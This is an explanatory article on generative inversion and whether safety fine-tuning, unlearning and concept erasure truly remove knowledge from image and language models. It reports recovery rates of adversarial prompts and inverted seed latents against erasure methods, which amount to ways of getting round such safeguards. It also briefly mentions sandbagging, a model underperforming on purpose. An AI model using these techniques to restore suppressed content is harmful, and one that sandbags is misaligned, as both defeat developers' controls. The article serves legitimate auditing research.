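# What generative inversion reveals about residual knowledge after safety fine-tuning

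## How generative models work and what safety fine-tuning changes

Generative inversion is the search for an input that leads a trained model to a chosen result. The result may be an output, such as a picture or a passage of text, or a vector from inside the model. Inversion is used in image editing, and researchers have also applied it to models that have gone through safety fine-tuning. In safety fine-tuning, a developer tries to stop a model from producing certain content by training it further or by directly editing its weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

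Developers usually check safety fine-tuning by requesting the forbidden content and confirming that the model doesn't produce it. This check covers only the requests that somebody thought of. Generative inversion starts with the forbidden content and searches for any input that leads to it. Finding one suggests that the model still has residual knowledge, meaning information about that content stored in its weights. The strength of this inference depends on how the model works and which parts of it the fine-tuning changed.

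### From noise to a picture

Much of the evidence on image models comes from Stable Diffusion, an openly released family of text-to-image models, especially version 1.4. It is a latent diffusion model, a design that *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced to save computation. A diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise in many small steps, which is slow on raw pixels. Rombach and colleagues report that an earlier pixel-based model takes about five days to make 50,000 pictures on one A100 graphics processor. They therefore split the job between two models. The first is an autoencoder, whose encoder $\mathcal{E}$ compresses a picture $x$ into a smaller array $z = \mathcal{E}(x)$, the latent, and whose decoder $\mathcal{D}$ turns a latent back into a picture very close to the original. The second is the diffusion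 model, which works only on latents. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, or 786,432 numbers, becomes a latent of 16,384 numbers.

To train the diffusion part, one takes the latent of a training picture, mixes in Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ to a randomly chosen degree $t$, and has a network predict the noise. The network is a U-Net, written $\epsilon_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights. Training lowers the average squared error of the prediction:

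$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\right\|_2^2\right]$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent and $c$ is the text that accompanies the picture. The formula has no separate term for sunflowers or faces. The weights encode information about them only because it helps to tell picture from noise, so nobody can simply look up where a concept is stored and delete it.

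Generation runs the process in reverse. It starts from a seed latent, an array of pure noise. At each step the U-Net predicts the noise in the current latent and a sampling rule removes some of it. After perhaps fifty steps, the decoder turns the cleaned latent into a picture. Some sampling rules also add a little fresh noise, but DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models) can run without adding any. *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that in this case the same seed latent, prompt and weights always lead to the same result. Looking for the seed behind a particular picture would make little sense without this property.

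The prompt enters the U-Net separately, through its cross-attention layers. A text encoder (CLIP's, in Stable Diffusion 1.4) first converts the words into a list of vectors. In each cross-attention layer, the half-finished picture supplies "queries", while two matrices, $W_k$ and $W_v$, convert the text vectors into "keys" and "values". Where a query matches a key, the layer adds the corresponding value to that region of the picture. This gives words their visual meaning, but the rest of the U-Net also shapes what appears. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) compared two similar pictures of a car, one made from a prompt containing the word "car" and one from a prompt without it. The contribution of cross-attention depended on the word, but the self-attention layers, which relate parts of the picture to one another, contributed car features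 in both.

The prompt can also be empty. When CompVis, the group that published the model, trained version 1.4, it dropped the text in 10% of cases, so the same network can predict noise with a prompt or without one. Ordinary image generation uses both predictions. At each step the sampler computes

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing) + \alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing)\right]$$

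with $\varnothing$ for the empty prompt and $\alpha$ greater than 1. The bracket is the difference that the prompt makes, and the sampler exaggerates it. This trick, classifier-free guidance, keeps pictures close to their prompts. It also gave researchers an idea for erasing things, since one can run the same arithmetic with the sign reversed.

### From tokens to text

A language model has no noise to remove. It begins by cutting its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks each one up in a table that assigns it a vector, the token's embedding. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors, mixing information between positions, so that the vector at the end of "the bank of the river" comes to reflect the whole phrase. The intermediate vectors are the model's hidden states. At the last position, the model multiplies the final hidden state $h$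 by a matrix $U$ to obtain one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p(\text{next token} = w) = \frac{e^{(Uh)_w}}{\sum_{v} e^{(Uh)_v}}$$

A sampling rule picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the input, and the computation repeats.

Two properties of this design help with inversion. First, the layers above the embedding table accept any vector of the right length, including vectors that match no word, so a researcher with access to the weights can feed in inputs that no user could type. Second, every hidden state is a function of the input text, so someone who obtains one may be able to recover the text. The same is true of the embedding models behind many search systems, which compute a single vector for a whole passage.

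### The kinds of safety fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is only one way to keep a model from producing something. The first public Stable Diffusion came with a filter that blocked unsafe images after generation, but anyone with the code could switch it off. For version 2.0, the developers filtered the training data and retrained the model, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. Gandikota and colleagues found that, on the 4,703 prompts of a benchmark for inappropriate images, a nudity detector still flagged 417 images from the new model, compared with 796 from version 1.4. Given the drawbacks of both methods, changing the weights of a finished model looked like the practical compromise.

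The most familiar form of safety fine-tuning in language models is refusal training. Developers pair harmful requests with polite refusals and train the model to produce those refusals. They may also show it pairs of answers and raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. *Generative Model Unlearning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classes targets of this kind as behaviours, because whether something counts as a violation depends on the request and the response together. The training changes which answer the model gives to a question, but it contains no term that penalises the model for storing the facts a harmful answer would use.

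Unlearning aims at the stored material itself: a set of documents, a person's data, a body of hazardous knowledge. The ideal is a model that behaves as if it had never seen the data. Training one from scratch without them is usually too expensive, so developers adjust the model they have. According to Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, most methods that work by optimisation minimise a sum of this form:

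$$J = \lambda_f L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda_r L_{\text{retain}} + \gamma\,\Omega$$

The first term is low when the model does badly on the material to forget. In the simplest version, gradient ascent, it is the ordinary training loss with a minus sign. The second term protects performance on everything else, and the optional third penalises distance from the original weights, so both favour small changes. If a small adjustment that blocks access to a passage lowers the first term as much as removing the passage would, the objective gives no advantage to removal. Xu and colleagues therefore hold that a refusal does not by itself show that the knowledge has been removed.

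Concept erasure, the counterpart for image models, edits a model so that it no longer depicts a chosen object, style, person or kind of content. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) sorts the methods by the part of the model they change. Four of these methods recur in the inversion experiments.

ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), the method of Gandikota and colleagues, fine-tunes the U-Net. It keeps a frozen copy $\theta^*$ of the original and trains the new weights so that, when the prompt names the concept $c$, their prediction matches

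$$\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, \varnothing) - \eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, \varnothing)\right]$$

which is the guidance formula with its sign reversed, so that the concept's name now steers away from the concept. The variant ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers; ESD-u changes the other layers.

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) presents UCE, which needs no training. UCE solves a least-squares problem for new $W_k$ and $W_v$ that give an artist's name the keys and values of a generic substitute like "art" and preserve those of a list of protected concepts. The edit takes less than a minute. It works on any architecture with linear projections of this kind, so *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) still includes it as a baseline for newer systems.

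*Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes AdvUnlearn, which fine-tunes the text encoder and leaves the U-Net unchanged. The method alternates between searching for a perturbed prompt that brings back the erased concept and training the encoder against that prompt. It uses 243 harmless prompts to preserve image quality.

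*STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) also alternates between attacking and repairing the model, but only to collect attacks. Because repeated erasing damages the model's other images, the method then returns to the original model and fine-tunes it once against all the collected attacks, using "anchor" concepts to preserve the rest of its output.

### The case of Van Gogh

Suppose a developer uses ESD-x to erase Vincent van Gogh's style from a model. The prompt "a wheat field in the style of Van Gogh" used to produce thick, swirling strokes and now produces an ordinary wheat field. Gandikota and colleagues regarded such a result as permanent and wrote that a user could not circumvent it even with access to the weights. They also recommended ESD-x for erasing artists' styles because it takes effect specifically when the prompt names the artist and hardly disturbs other styles.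 This specificity is useful in a product, but it makes the wheat field result weak evidence about what the weights contain, because both the fine-tuning and the test rely on the artist's name.

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* that an image model given a string of random letters still returns a coherent picture. One would therefore expect a pleasant wheat field whether the style had gone or the words "Van Gogh" had merely become as meaningless to the U-Net as the random letters.

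Altered prompts can reveal some of the knowledge that remains after erasure. Zhang and colleagues ran an automated search for such prompts against several models with Van Gogh's style erased. They measured the recovery rate, the share of attempts in which a detector finds the target in the output (many papers call it the attack success rate). It was 96% for UCE, 36% for ESD and 2% for AdvUnlearn. The UCE and ESD results show that those models could still produce the style after its name stopped eliciting it. Any information the U-Net held about Van Gogh's brushwork also remains after AdvUnlearn, despite the 2% rate, because the procedure doesn't change that network's weights.

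In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues took a text encoder they had trained to suppress nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and plugged it into version 1.5 without further fine-tuning. The recovery rate under attack fell from 95.74% to 16.20%, even though nothing had been erased from that model's U-Net. *TEA* (2026), which also applies text-encoder erasure to the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5, reports that methods of this type resist adversarial prompts better than the alternatives. A method can evidently resist such prompts well without attempting to remove the concept from the image-making network.

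Some tests give the model more than a text prompt. Lu and colleagues had the original Stable Diffusion start a Van Gogh picture, stopped it after 5 of 50 steps, and gave the unfinished latent to the UCE model to complete. The style came back. UCE very likely did leave the style in the weights, but this test cannot separate what the UCE model contributed from what the latent already contained. The original model still had the style, and its five steps may already have settled some of the composition and colour.

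### Two directions of inversion

That mixture is present in every kind of inversion, though it takes a different form depending on which way the inverted network normally runs.

Inverting a generator means working back from an output to an input. An image model has two inputs, a seed latent and a prompt. Diffusion inversion finds a seed latent from which the model can regenerate a given picture. It works even with an empty prompt, which removes the text path from the test. Textual inversion keeps the prompt and learns a new word embedding from a few example pictures. The nearest equivalents for language models are training-data extraction, which tries to get a model to output passages from its training set, and soft-prompt optimisation, which tunes a sequence of input vectors that need not correspond to any words.

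Inverting an encoder means reconstructing a text from the internal vector that the model computed from it. The text was supplied as input by a user, so successful inversion shows that the vector preserves it, but not that the model's weights would supply it to someone without the vector. An audit of residual knowledge has to distinguish between information preserved in a vector and information that can be recovered from the weights alone.

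The same caution applies when a search for inputs that bring back erased content is used to judge what a generator's weights retain. Xiang and colleagues treat a picture that an erased model regenerates from an empty prompt as evidence that erasure cut the link between text and image but left the visual knowledge in place. However, their procedure starts from a picture of the forbidden content and can adjust all 16,384 numbers of the seed latent until the output matches, whereas a word embedding in the same model has 768. An input that large could carry a good part of the picture itself. A failed search is also hard to interpret, because it can stop too early or search only prompts when the input that works is a seed.

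## What it means for knowledge to remain in a model

Whether a model retains knowledge of Van Gogh's style after an attempt to erase it depends on what "knowledge" means. At least five meanings are in use, and the same model can retain knowledge of the style in one sense but not in another.

### Five senses of "the model still knows it"

In the plainest sense, knowledge remains in a model if the target is *promptable*, meaning that ordinary prompts produce it. A single success is weak evidence, since a picture may come out swirling by chance. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) therefore counts a capability as present only if the model's average score over many queries and prompts is clearly above a baseline and remains so after small changes in wording. An API provider, a company that runs the model on its own servers and lets customers send it requests, will care about this sense first.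 *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) argues for a much stricter standard in general, but grants that it is often enough for the model not to answer when the goal is only to control its output.

The target is *reachable* if any input makes the model produce it, including nonsense strings, vectors that match no word, and specially chosen seed latents. An API provider has to worry about the strings a determined user might type, but a publisher of open weights has to worry about every such input, because anyone can download the model.

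Knowledge is *relearnable* if a small change to the weights brings it back. This matters to publishers of open weights, because anyone who downloads a model can fine-tune it. A test of relearnability has to specify how the change is measured, such as in training steps, examples or distance from the old weights. It also has to include a comparison, because enough Van Gogh pictures would teach his style to a model that had never seen one. Yoon and colleagues recommend fine-tuning on harmless data and comparing the result with a retrained reference, a model trained from scratch without the target data. If the target reappears in the unlearned model but does not appear in the reference, some of its influence had remained.

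A target can also be *readable*, meaning that someone who inspects the model's hidden states can find it there, whatever the model outputs. The usual tool is a probe, a small predictor trained on those states. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) feed the same text to a model before and after unlearning and measure how much information the hidden states contain about whether the text was meant to be forgotten. They define residual knowledge as the part of this information present in the states both before and after unlearning. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, it was 0.41 bits after gradient ascent and 0.002 bits for a retrained reference. They recommend such audits to developers and regulators, and compare them to reading a program's source code instead of testing it from outside. The measure is narrow, however,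 because a probe can recognise a passage as one of the forgotten ones without recovering what it says.

Finally, the target data are *traceable* if the model differs from the retrained reference. Because training involves chance, the strict test compares the range of models that unlearning might produce with the range that retraining might produce. This sense may matter to a copyright holder who objects to the use of a work, or to a regulator who enforces a person's right to have data deleted. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model, without permission, on mathematical reasoning written by another company's model. If the developer later makes the model refuse to reproduce those texts, but it still solves problems that the reference cannot, the texts' influence remains. Conversely, a retrained model may recite a passage from a deleted book because other documents quote it.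 Nothing is then traceable to the deleted copy, so a copyright holder who wants the passage never to appear has to ask for more than the removal of traceable influence.

Knowledge can remain in one of these senses but not another, even in a network small enough to inspect completely. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, built networks that compress 16 features into 4 numbers and then reconstruct them. In 100 of these networks, features A and B pointed in opposite directions. Further training, with the compressing part frozen, stopped these networks from reporting B. Their B output then distinguished inputs with B from inputs without it about as well as guessing, with an AUROC of 0.505, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The feature was no longer promptable, but restoring the original value of a single number, the bias of the B output, recovered much of it and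 raised the AUROC to 0.815.

A stronger output is easy to mistake for recovery, as a second repair shows. When Samanta and colleagues replaced B's clipped score with its absolute value, the output rose, but it rose more for inputs that contained only A, and the result (0.159) was far worse than guessing. In a separate set of 30 networks, they let the compressing part train at full speed as well. Restoring the bias no longer helped (0.501), and the score of a linear probe of the hidden state fell from 0.867 to 0.511. More flexible predictors could still detect traces of B. Whether information can be read from a model therefore depends on the predictor one trains, and a failed probe does not prove that the information is gone.

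### The allowed inputs decide the answer

Reachability is the sense that inversion tests most directly. One can write it as

$$\exists\, u \in U : G(u) \in C$$

Here $G$ is the model with its weights and sampling rule fixed, $C$ is the set of outputs that count as the target, and $U$ is the set of inputs the auditor allows. In the Van Gogh case, $C$ might contain every picture that a style classifier assigns to the painter. $U$ might contain only English sentences, all token strings, all word embeddings, or all seed latents.

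Enlarging $U$ can change the answer from no to yes but never from yes to no. A success is therefore more informative when $U$ is small, and the reverse holds for a proof that nothing works. A claim that a concept can or cannot be generated is incomplete unless it specifies $U$. Xu and colleagues include a similar restriction in their standard for language models, under which a claim of removal holds only for the routes, access conditions and times that were declared in advance and tested.

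With a rich enough $U$, the answer is yes for almost any model and almost any target. In a latent diffusion model, for example, if $U$ includes finished latents, one can encode any photograph, decode the result, and get the photograph back. In a language model, the softmax function gives every token a probability above zero, so a model that samples freely could in principle produce any text from any prompt. To keep the formula from being trivially true, one has to fix the sampling so that each input has one output, or require a minimum probability.

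*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves more generally that GPT-style transformers, and diffusion models with deterministic samplers, are almost always surjective, meaning that every possible output has at least one input that produces it. "Almost always" means for all settings of the weights except a set of measure zero, which a random draw would practically never hit.

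The argument is short for the kind of layer that most current language models use. Such a layer computes

$$g(x) = f(\mathrm{LN}(x)) + x$$

where LN, layer normalisation, rescales the vector $x$ to a standard size before the function $f$ acts on it. To get a chosen output $y$, one needs an $x$ with

$$x = y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$$

Because LN's output is bounded, $f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$ has length at most some number $M$. The right-hand side therefore maps the ball of radius $\|y\| + M$ into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map of a ball into itself has at least one fixed point, and that point is the input we wanted. A stack of such layers has the same property.

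This argument does not depend on what $f$ has learnt. It would hold even for a model that had never been trained on a painting, so the existence of such an input is not evidence of residual knowledge. The theorem also allows arbitrary vectors as inputs, whereas an API user can send only tokens, and it does not guarantee that anyone could find the right input with a feasible amount of computation, as Jiang and Haghtalab point out.

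A sensible $U$ for auditing the weights contains only inputs too small to hold the target. Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 carry at most 312 bits, or 39 bytes. If such a prompt, with a seed chosen beforehand, produces a detailed copy of a particular photograph, nearly all the detail must have come from the weights. The seed has to be chosen beforehand because a seed latent, at 16 bits per number, takes up 32 kilobytes, about the size of a compressed photograph. Counting bits works less well for a style. Thousands of different pictures count as Van Gogh, so an input needs to supply much less information to reach one of them. A single word embedding might describe thick, swirling strokes to a model that had lost its knowledge of the painter but could still draw strokes.

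### Rival ways of drawing the line

Researchers have proposed several pairs of terms to replace "forgotten", and the pairs divide the cases differently.

Lu and colleagues classify concept erasure by its mechanism. In *guidance-based avoidance*, fine-tuning disrupts how the prompt steers the image, but the concept itself may remain in the model. In *destruction-based removal*, the prompt still steers the image, but the model assigns images of the concept such low probability that generation ends at a neighbouring concept instead. The substitutes should therefore be more consistent after destruction than after avoidance. Lu and colleagues write that, ideally, a model whose concept has been destroyed would not generate it under any circumstances. By the theorem above, almost no diffusion model with a deterministic sampler can meet that ideal unless the inputs are restricted. Lu and colleagues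 also found methods that looked like avoidance under some tests and destruction under others. They leave open how a perfect erasure of Van Gogh should affect a related painter such as Edvard Munch.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) distinguishes concealment from erasure by the model's behaviour. A capability is *concealed* if a prompt, password or other trigger can bring it back without changing the weights, and *erased* if no such trigger works. Concealment includes sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose. Erasure includes the unlearning methods RMU, which distorts a model's hidden states on the forgotten material, and NPO, which trains the model to prefer other answers. Dingeto accepts that light fine-tuning can restore some of what these methods removed, so "erased" knowledge may be relearnable. An API provider might tolerate that risk, but a publisher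 of open weights should not.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* draws nearly the same distinction, between latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can elicit, and absent ones, which require training. Other authors would object to classifying the capabilities RMU targets as absent. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) has three levels: behavioural suppression, a weakened internal representation that still allows partial recovery, and true forgetting, where the model behaves like one trained without the data. An RMU model that fine-tuning can partly restore belongs on the middle level. Yoon and colleagues call RMU obfuscation and do not count it as machine unlearning.

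Dingeto's criterion and that of Lu and colleagues can also lead to opposite verdicts on the same model. Judged by its mechanism, AdvUnlearn is avoidance, because it changes only the text encoder. Yet adversarial prompts hardly ever brought back Van Gogh's style, so Dingeto's test would count the style as almost erased if only prompts may be used to elicit it. The verdict could change if the auditor may also choose the seed latent or restore the old text encoder. Dingeto devised the criterion for language models, but the difficulty is general, because "recoverable at inference time" means reachable, and what is reachable depends on $U$.

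A separate question is how much data should stop influencing the model. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) define two goals for a training set $D$ and a forget set $S$. *Untraining* should produce a model like one trained on $D$ without $S$. *Unlearning* treats $S$ as a sample of some concept or behaviour and should produce a model like one trained without $S^{\text{full}}$, the larger set of all instances of that concept or behaviour.

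Suppose $S$ holds ten photographs of *Sunflowers* and the rest of the training data includes thousands of images of other Van Gogh paintings. A model retrained without the ten would still learn the style from the others, so successful untraining leaves the style almost intact, while successful unlearning must remove it. The two coincide only if $S$ contains every training example of the style. Triantafillou and colleagues set aside the difference between deleting knowledge and suppressing it, so untraining and unlearning do not correspond to concealment and erasure.

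Yoon and colleagues reserve "machine unlearning" for what Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining. Removing dangerous knowledge is a standard example of unlearning for Triantafillou and colleagues, but Yoon and colleagues consider it a different problem that needs a different name. The disagreement is partly about words, since both groups define their central term by a retrained reference. But Yoon and colleagues also make the substantive point that a policy, not a list of training documents, determines whether a ban on help with bomb-making covers only instructions or also the relevant chemistry. Triantafillou and colleagues concede part of this. They admit that nobody may be able to list $S^{\text{full}}$ in practice, and they exclude general abilities such as edge detection, which a model could learn from almost any picture.

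### Hard cases

Suppose a developer erases centaurs from an image model but keeps people and horses. A user asks for a man's torso rising from the shoulders of a horse, and gets a centaur. The target is promptable, but it may not be traceable, because a model trained without a single centaur might combine the parts just as well. In that case the erasure left nothing behind, and the picture comes from knowledge that the developer meant to keep. A publisher who must prevent such pictures could then do so only by removing one of the parts or damaging the model's ability to combine them. The same problem arises with facts. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that should forget that Paris is the capital of France must also stop placing the Eiffel Tower in the French capital.

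A search over seed latents may well find one from which an image model reproduces a photograph taken this morning, even if the model was trained before then. The photograph is reachable, but no ordinary prompt produces it, and it cannot be traceable because there is no training example to leave out. If reachability by seed latent were enough for residual knowledge, the model would have contained knowledge of the photograph before anyone took it. The weights supply only general information, such as how light falls on skin or how leaves overlap.

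If a user pastes in a page of a novel and asks a language model to repeat it, the output is in $C$. The prompt is in ordinary English, so narrowing $U$ does not exclude this case unless $U$ also excludes prompts that contain the answer. Prompts that contain only part of the answer are harder to judge. If the user supplies the first half of the page and the model continues with the second half word for word, the second half must come largely from the weights. If the user supplies the first letter of every word, the prompt and the model's general command of English may both contribute a good deal. Judging that case would require knowing how well a model that had never seen the novel does with the same letters.

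Lastly, a model may be able to state a fact but not use it. For example, it may correctly complete a sentence about a solvent's boiling point, but not use the number when asked how to separate that solvent from another. If $C$ contains sentences that state the boiling point, the fact remains, but if $C$ contains workable separations, it does not, or at least this prompt has not brought it out. With the unauthorised reasoning texts, the reverse may happen, and a model might use what it learnt without being able to recite any of it. A regulator worried about weapons should mostly ask about use, while for a copyright holder who objects to copies of a text, recitation is enough, even if the model can do nothing else with the text.

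## Finding the noise that regenerates an erased image

After the concept of a church is erased from an image model, the model may not produce a church from any prompt an auditor tries, but may still produce one from a particular array of noise. The auditor can search for this array, called the seed latent, using diffusion inversion, which works back through the sampling steps from a finished picture. The auditor then runs the same model forwards from the seed latent to check whether the picture returns. Most of these audits use DDIM inversion, which was first adopted for image editing, or a refinement of it.

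### Running the sampler backwards

In training, a latent at noise level $t$ is a weighted sum of the clean latent $z_0$ and Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The numbers $\bar\alpha_t$ come from a fixed schedule and fall from 1, where there is no noise, to almost 0, where there is little else. DDIM sampling moves from $z_t$ to the slightly cleaner $z_{t-1}$ in two parts. It first uses the U-Net's noise prediction, $\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$, to estimate the clean latent:

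$$\hat z_0 = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\left(z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\hat\epsilon\right)$$

It then mixes this estimate with the same predicted noise, at the next lower noise level:

$$z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat\epsilon$$

Nothing random enters, so one can hope to undo the step. Substituting the estimate $\hat z_0$ into the last equation, writing $\hat\epsilon$ out in full and rearranging gives

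$$z_t = a_t\,z_{t-1} + b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$$

where $a_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t/\bar\alpha_{t-1}}$ and $b_t = \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t} - a_t\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}$. The equation is exact but circular. To compute the noisier latent $z_t$, one needs the network's prediction at $z_t$, and nobody can solve a U-Net for its input by algebra.

Standard DDIM inversion breaks the circle with an approximation. It feeds the network the latent it already has:

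$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) \approx \epsilon_\theta(z_{t-1},t,c)$$

(Some versions also use the earlier noise level, $t-1$.) The approximation works if neighbouring latents are similar enough that the network predicts nearly the same noise for both. Otherwise, it introduces an error. For example, suppose the latent is a single number, with $a_t = 0.9$, $b_t = 0.4$ and $z_{t-1} = 2$, and the network always predicts half of its input. The exact equation is then $z_t = 1.8 + 0.2\,z_t$, so $z_t = 2.25$. The approximation gives $1.8 + 0.2 \times 2 = 2.2$.

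A small error like this would hardly matter on its own, but each step takes the previous result as its input. *FreeInv* (2025) attributes the flaws in reconstructed pictures to the mismatch between the two noise predictions, which accumulates until the path back to the picture diverges from the path away from it. Taking more, smaller steps helps, and *Schedule Your Edit* (2024) reports worse distortion with fewer steps. But even with 1,000 steps, the approximation is poor in the first steps of the inversion, close to the clean picture, according to Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani (2026) in *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*.

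The alternative is to solve the exact equation numerically. One takes the approximate answer, feeds it back into the right-hand side, and repeats:

$$z_t^{(n+1)} = a_t\,z_{t-1} + b_t\,\epsilon_\theta\big(z_t^{(n)},t,c\big)$$

In the example, the iteration goes from 2.2 to 2.24, then 2.248, and so on towards 2.25. The solution is a fixed point, a latent that the formula returns unchanged. The proof that almost every output has an input only required that a fixed point exist, but an auditor has to compute it. The iteration converges only if a change in the latent causes a smaller change in the term $b_t\,\epsilon_\theta$, which isn't guaranteed for a U-Net. *An Iteration-Free Fixed-Point Estimator for Diffusion Inversion* (2025) notes that satisfactory reconstructions can take many iterations, and *EasyInv* (2024) notes that the remaining errors sometimes add up to a worse result than plain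 DDIM inversion.

A good reconstruction does not mean the search found the right seed. Zeng and colleagues generated pictures of faces, bedrooms and churches from known seeds, inverted them, and compared the recovered seeds with the true ones. They also generated pictures from blends of the true and recovered seeds, which should look like the original if the two seeds are close. Fixed-point methods reconstructed the pictures well but did badly on the blends. They got better results on every measure when they used gradient descent for the first step only, adjusting the latent little by little to reduce the error. Their models were simple and took no text, but the result matters for erased models because a seed that regenerates a picture may be one the model would hardly ever start from. An audit usually has no true seed to compare with, since the picture is a photograph or comes from the model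 before erasure.

### With the erased prompt or without one

The auditor has to choose the prompt $c$ in these formulas. Xiang and colleagues tried two prompts with standard DDIM inversion on a model from which Van Gogh's style had been erased. With "Van Gogh style", the reconstruction failed completely, which they attribute to the erased model counteracting the prompt. With an empty prompt, the result was closer to the original picture but still lacked the style. They attribute this second failure to the inversion's approximation, whose errors grow faster without meaningful text to guide the predictions. In their later version, they add that the empty prompt fails to recover the target faithfully even on the model before erasure. Failure with an empty prompt therefore can't show that erasure worked.

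Inversion with the erased prompt tests whether the model can generate the picture while the edited text connection is active. An empty prompt still sends vectors into the cross-attention layers, but they carry no information about the target, so inversion with an empty prompt tests what the network can generate without a description of the picture.

Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, measured how much the choice matters. They erased ten kinds of object, from airplanes to trucks, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD, UCE and Receler, a method that trains against adversarial prompts. They inverted pictures from the original model and had a detector look for the object in the results:

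| Recovery rate (%) | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt naming the target, random seed | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Seed inverted on the erased model, empty prompt | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |
| Same, with the prompt "object" | 55.7 | 47.9 | 56.9 |
| Same, with the target's name | 57.5 | 91.2 | 59.7 |
| Seed inverted on the original model, empty prompt | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |

For ESD, using the target's name instead of an empty prompt lowers the rate from 92.9% to 57.5%, but the neutral word "object" lowers it just as much, so the drop is not good evidence of a defence against the name itself. Classifier-free guidance may explain part of this. With an empty prompt, the bracketed difference in the guidance formula is zero and the sampler uses the plain prediction. Any word adds a difference that the sampler amplifies, which pushes the image off the path that the inversion found.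 For UCE, the target's name hardly lowers the rate, perhaps because UCE has given that name the keys and values of something bland. Failure with the erased prompt is therefore weak evidence even about the text connection, unless the auditor also tries an unrelated word.

The last row shows that with UCE, seeds found on the original model work as well as new ones. UCE edits only the matrices that process the text, so with an empty prompt its network should behave almost like the original. With ESD, the old seeds work much less often. The fine-tuning has evidently changed which images those seeds produce, and the search on the erased model finds new seeds that compensate for this.

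### Good copies from likely seeds

Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic claim that erased models keep their concepts in this way, in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*. Because finding some seed proves little, they proposed a stricter hypothesis that a model that has lost a concept should have no *likely* seed that generates a high-quality picture of it. They tested nine erasure methods, including ESD, UCE and AdvUnlearn, on six concepts, though not every method on every concept: nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench (a fish).

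The copies were good. Rusanovsky and colleagues measured them by peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of pixel error on which 25 decibels means a typical error of about 6% of the brightness range and 34 decibels about 2%. The averages ranged from roughly 27 decibels for Van Gogh, whose brushstrokes are hard to copy, to 34 for nudity. They supplied captions during the inversion, although Xiang and colleagues found that the erased prompt blocked the reconstruction. The results probably differ because Rusanovsky and colleagues inverted the images more accurately, using a method that refines each step by fixed-point iteration.

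To decide whether a seed is likely, they used the distribution from which the model normally draws its seeds, a standard Gaussian in $k = 16{,}384$ dimensions. The negative log-likelihood of a seed $z$ is

$$\mathrm{NLL}(z) = \frac{k}{2}\log(2\pi) + \frac{1}{2}\|z\|_2^2$$

Random seeds have values close to 23,250. Since the raw values are hard to interpret, Rusanovsky and colleagues compared three sets: seeds inverted from pictures of the erased concept ($E$), seeds inverted from a reference set of everyday photographs ($R$), and random seeds ($\mathcal N$). Their *relative distance* is

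$$d_{\mathcal N}(E,R) = \frac{\mathrm{EMD}\big(\mathrm{NLL}(E),\,\mathrm{NLL}(\mathcal N)\big)}{\mathrm{EMD}\big(\mathrm{NLL}(R),\,\mathrm{NLL}(\mathcal N)\big)}$$

EMD, the earth mover's distance, measures how far the values in one distribution would have to shift to turn it into the other. A ratio near 1 means that the concept's seeds are about as typical as those of other pictures. Successful erasure should make the ratio large, and an illustrative example of good erasure in the paper has a ratio of 43. The highest ratio reported for an actual model is 2.49, for parachutes erased with ESD, and the paper concludes that the erased pictures remain plausible for the model.

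That conclusion needs some care. In Rusanovsky and colleagues' detailed results, ESD scores 2.43 on the parachutes, but the model before erasure already scores 2.17 on the same images, so most of the distance comes from the pictures rather than the erasure. Several erased models score around 0.5 on the tench, which they read as a sign that the concept was never forgotten, but the original model also scores 0.52.

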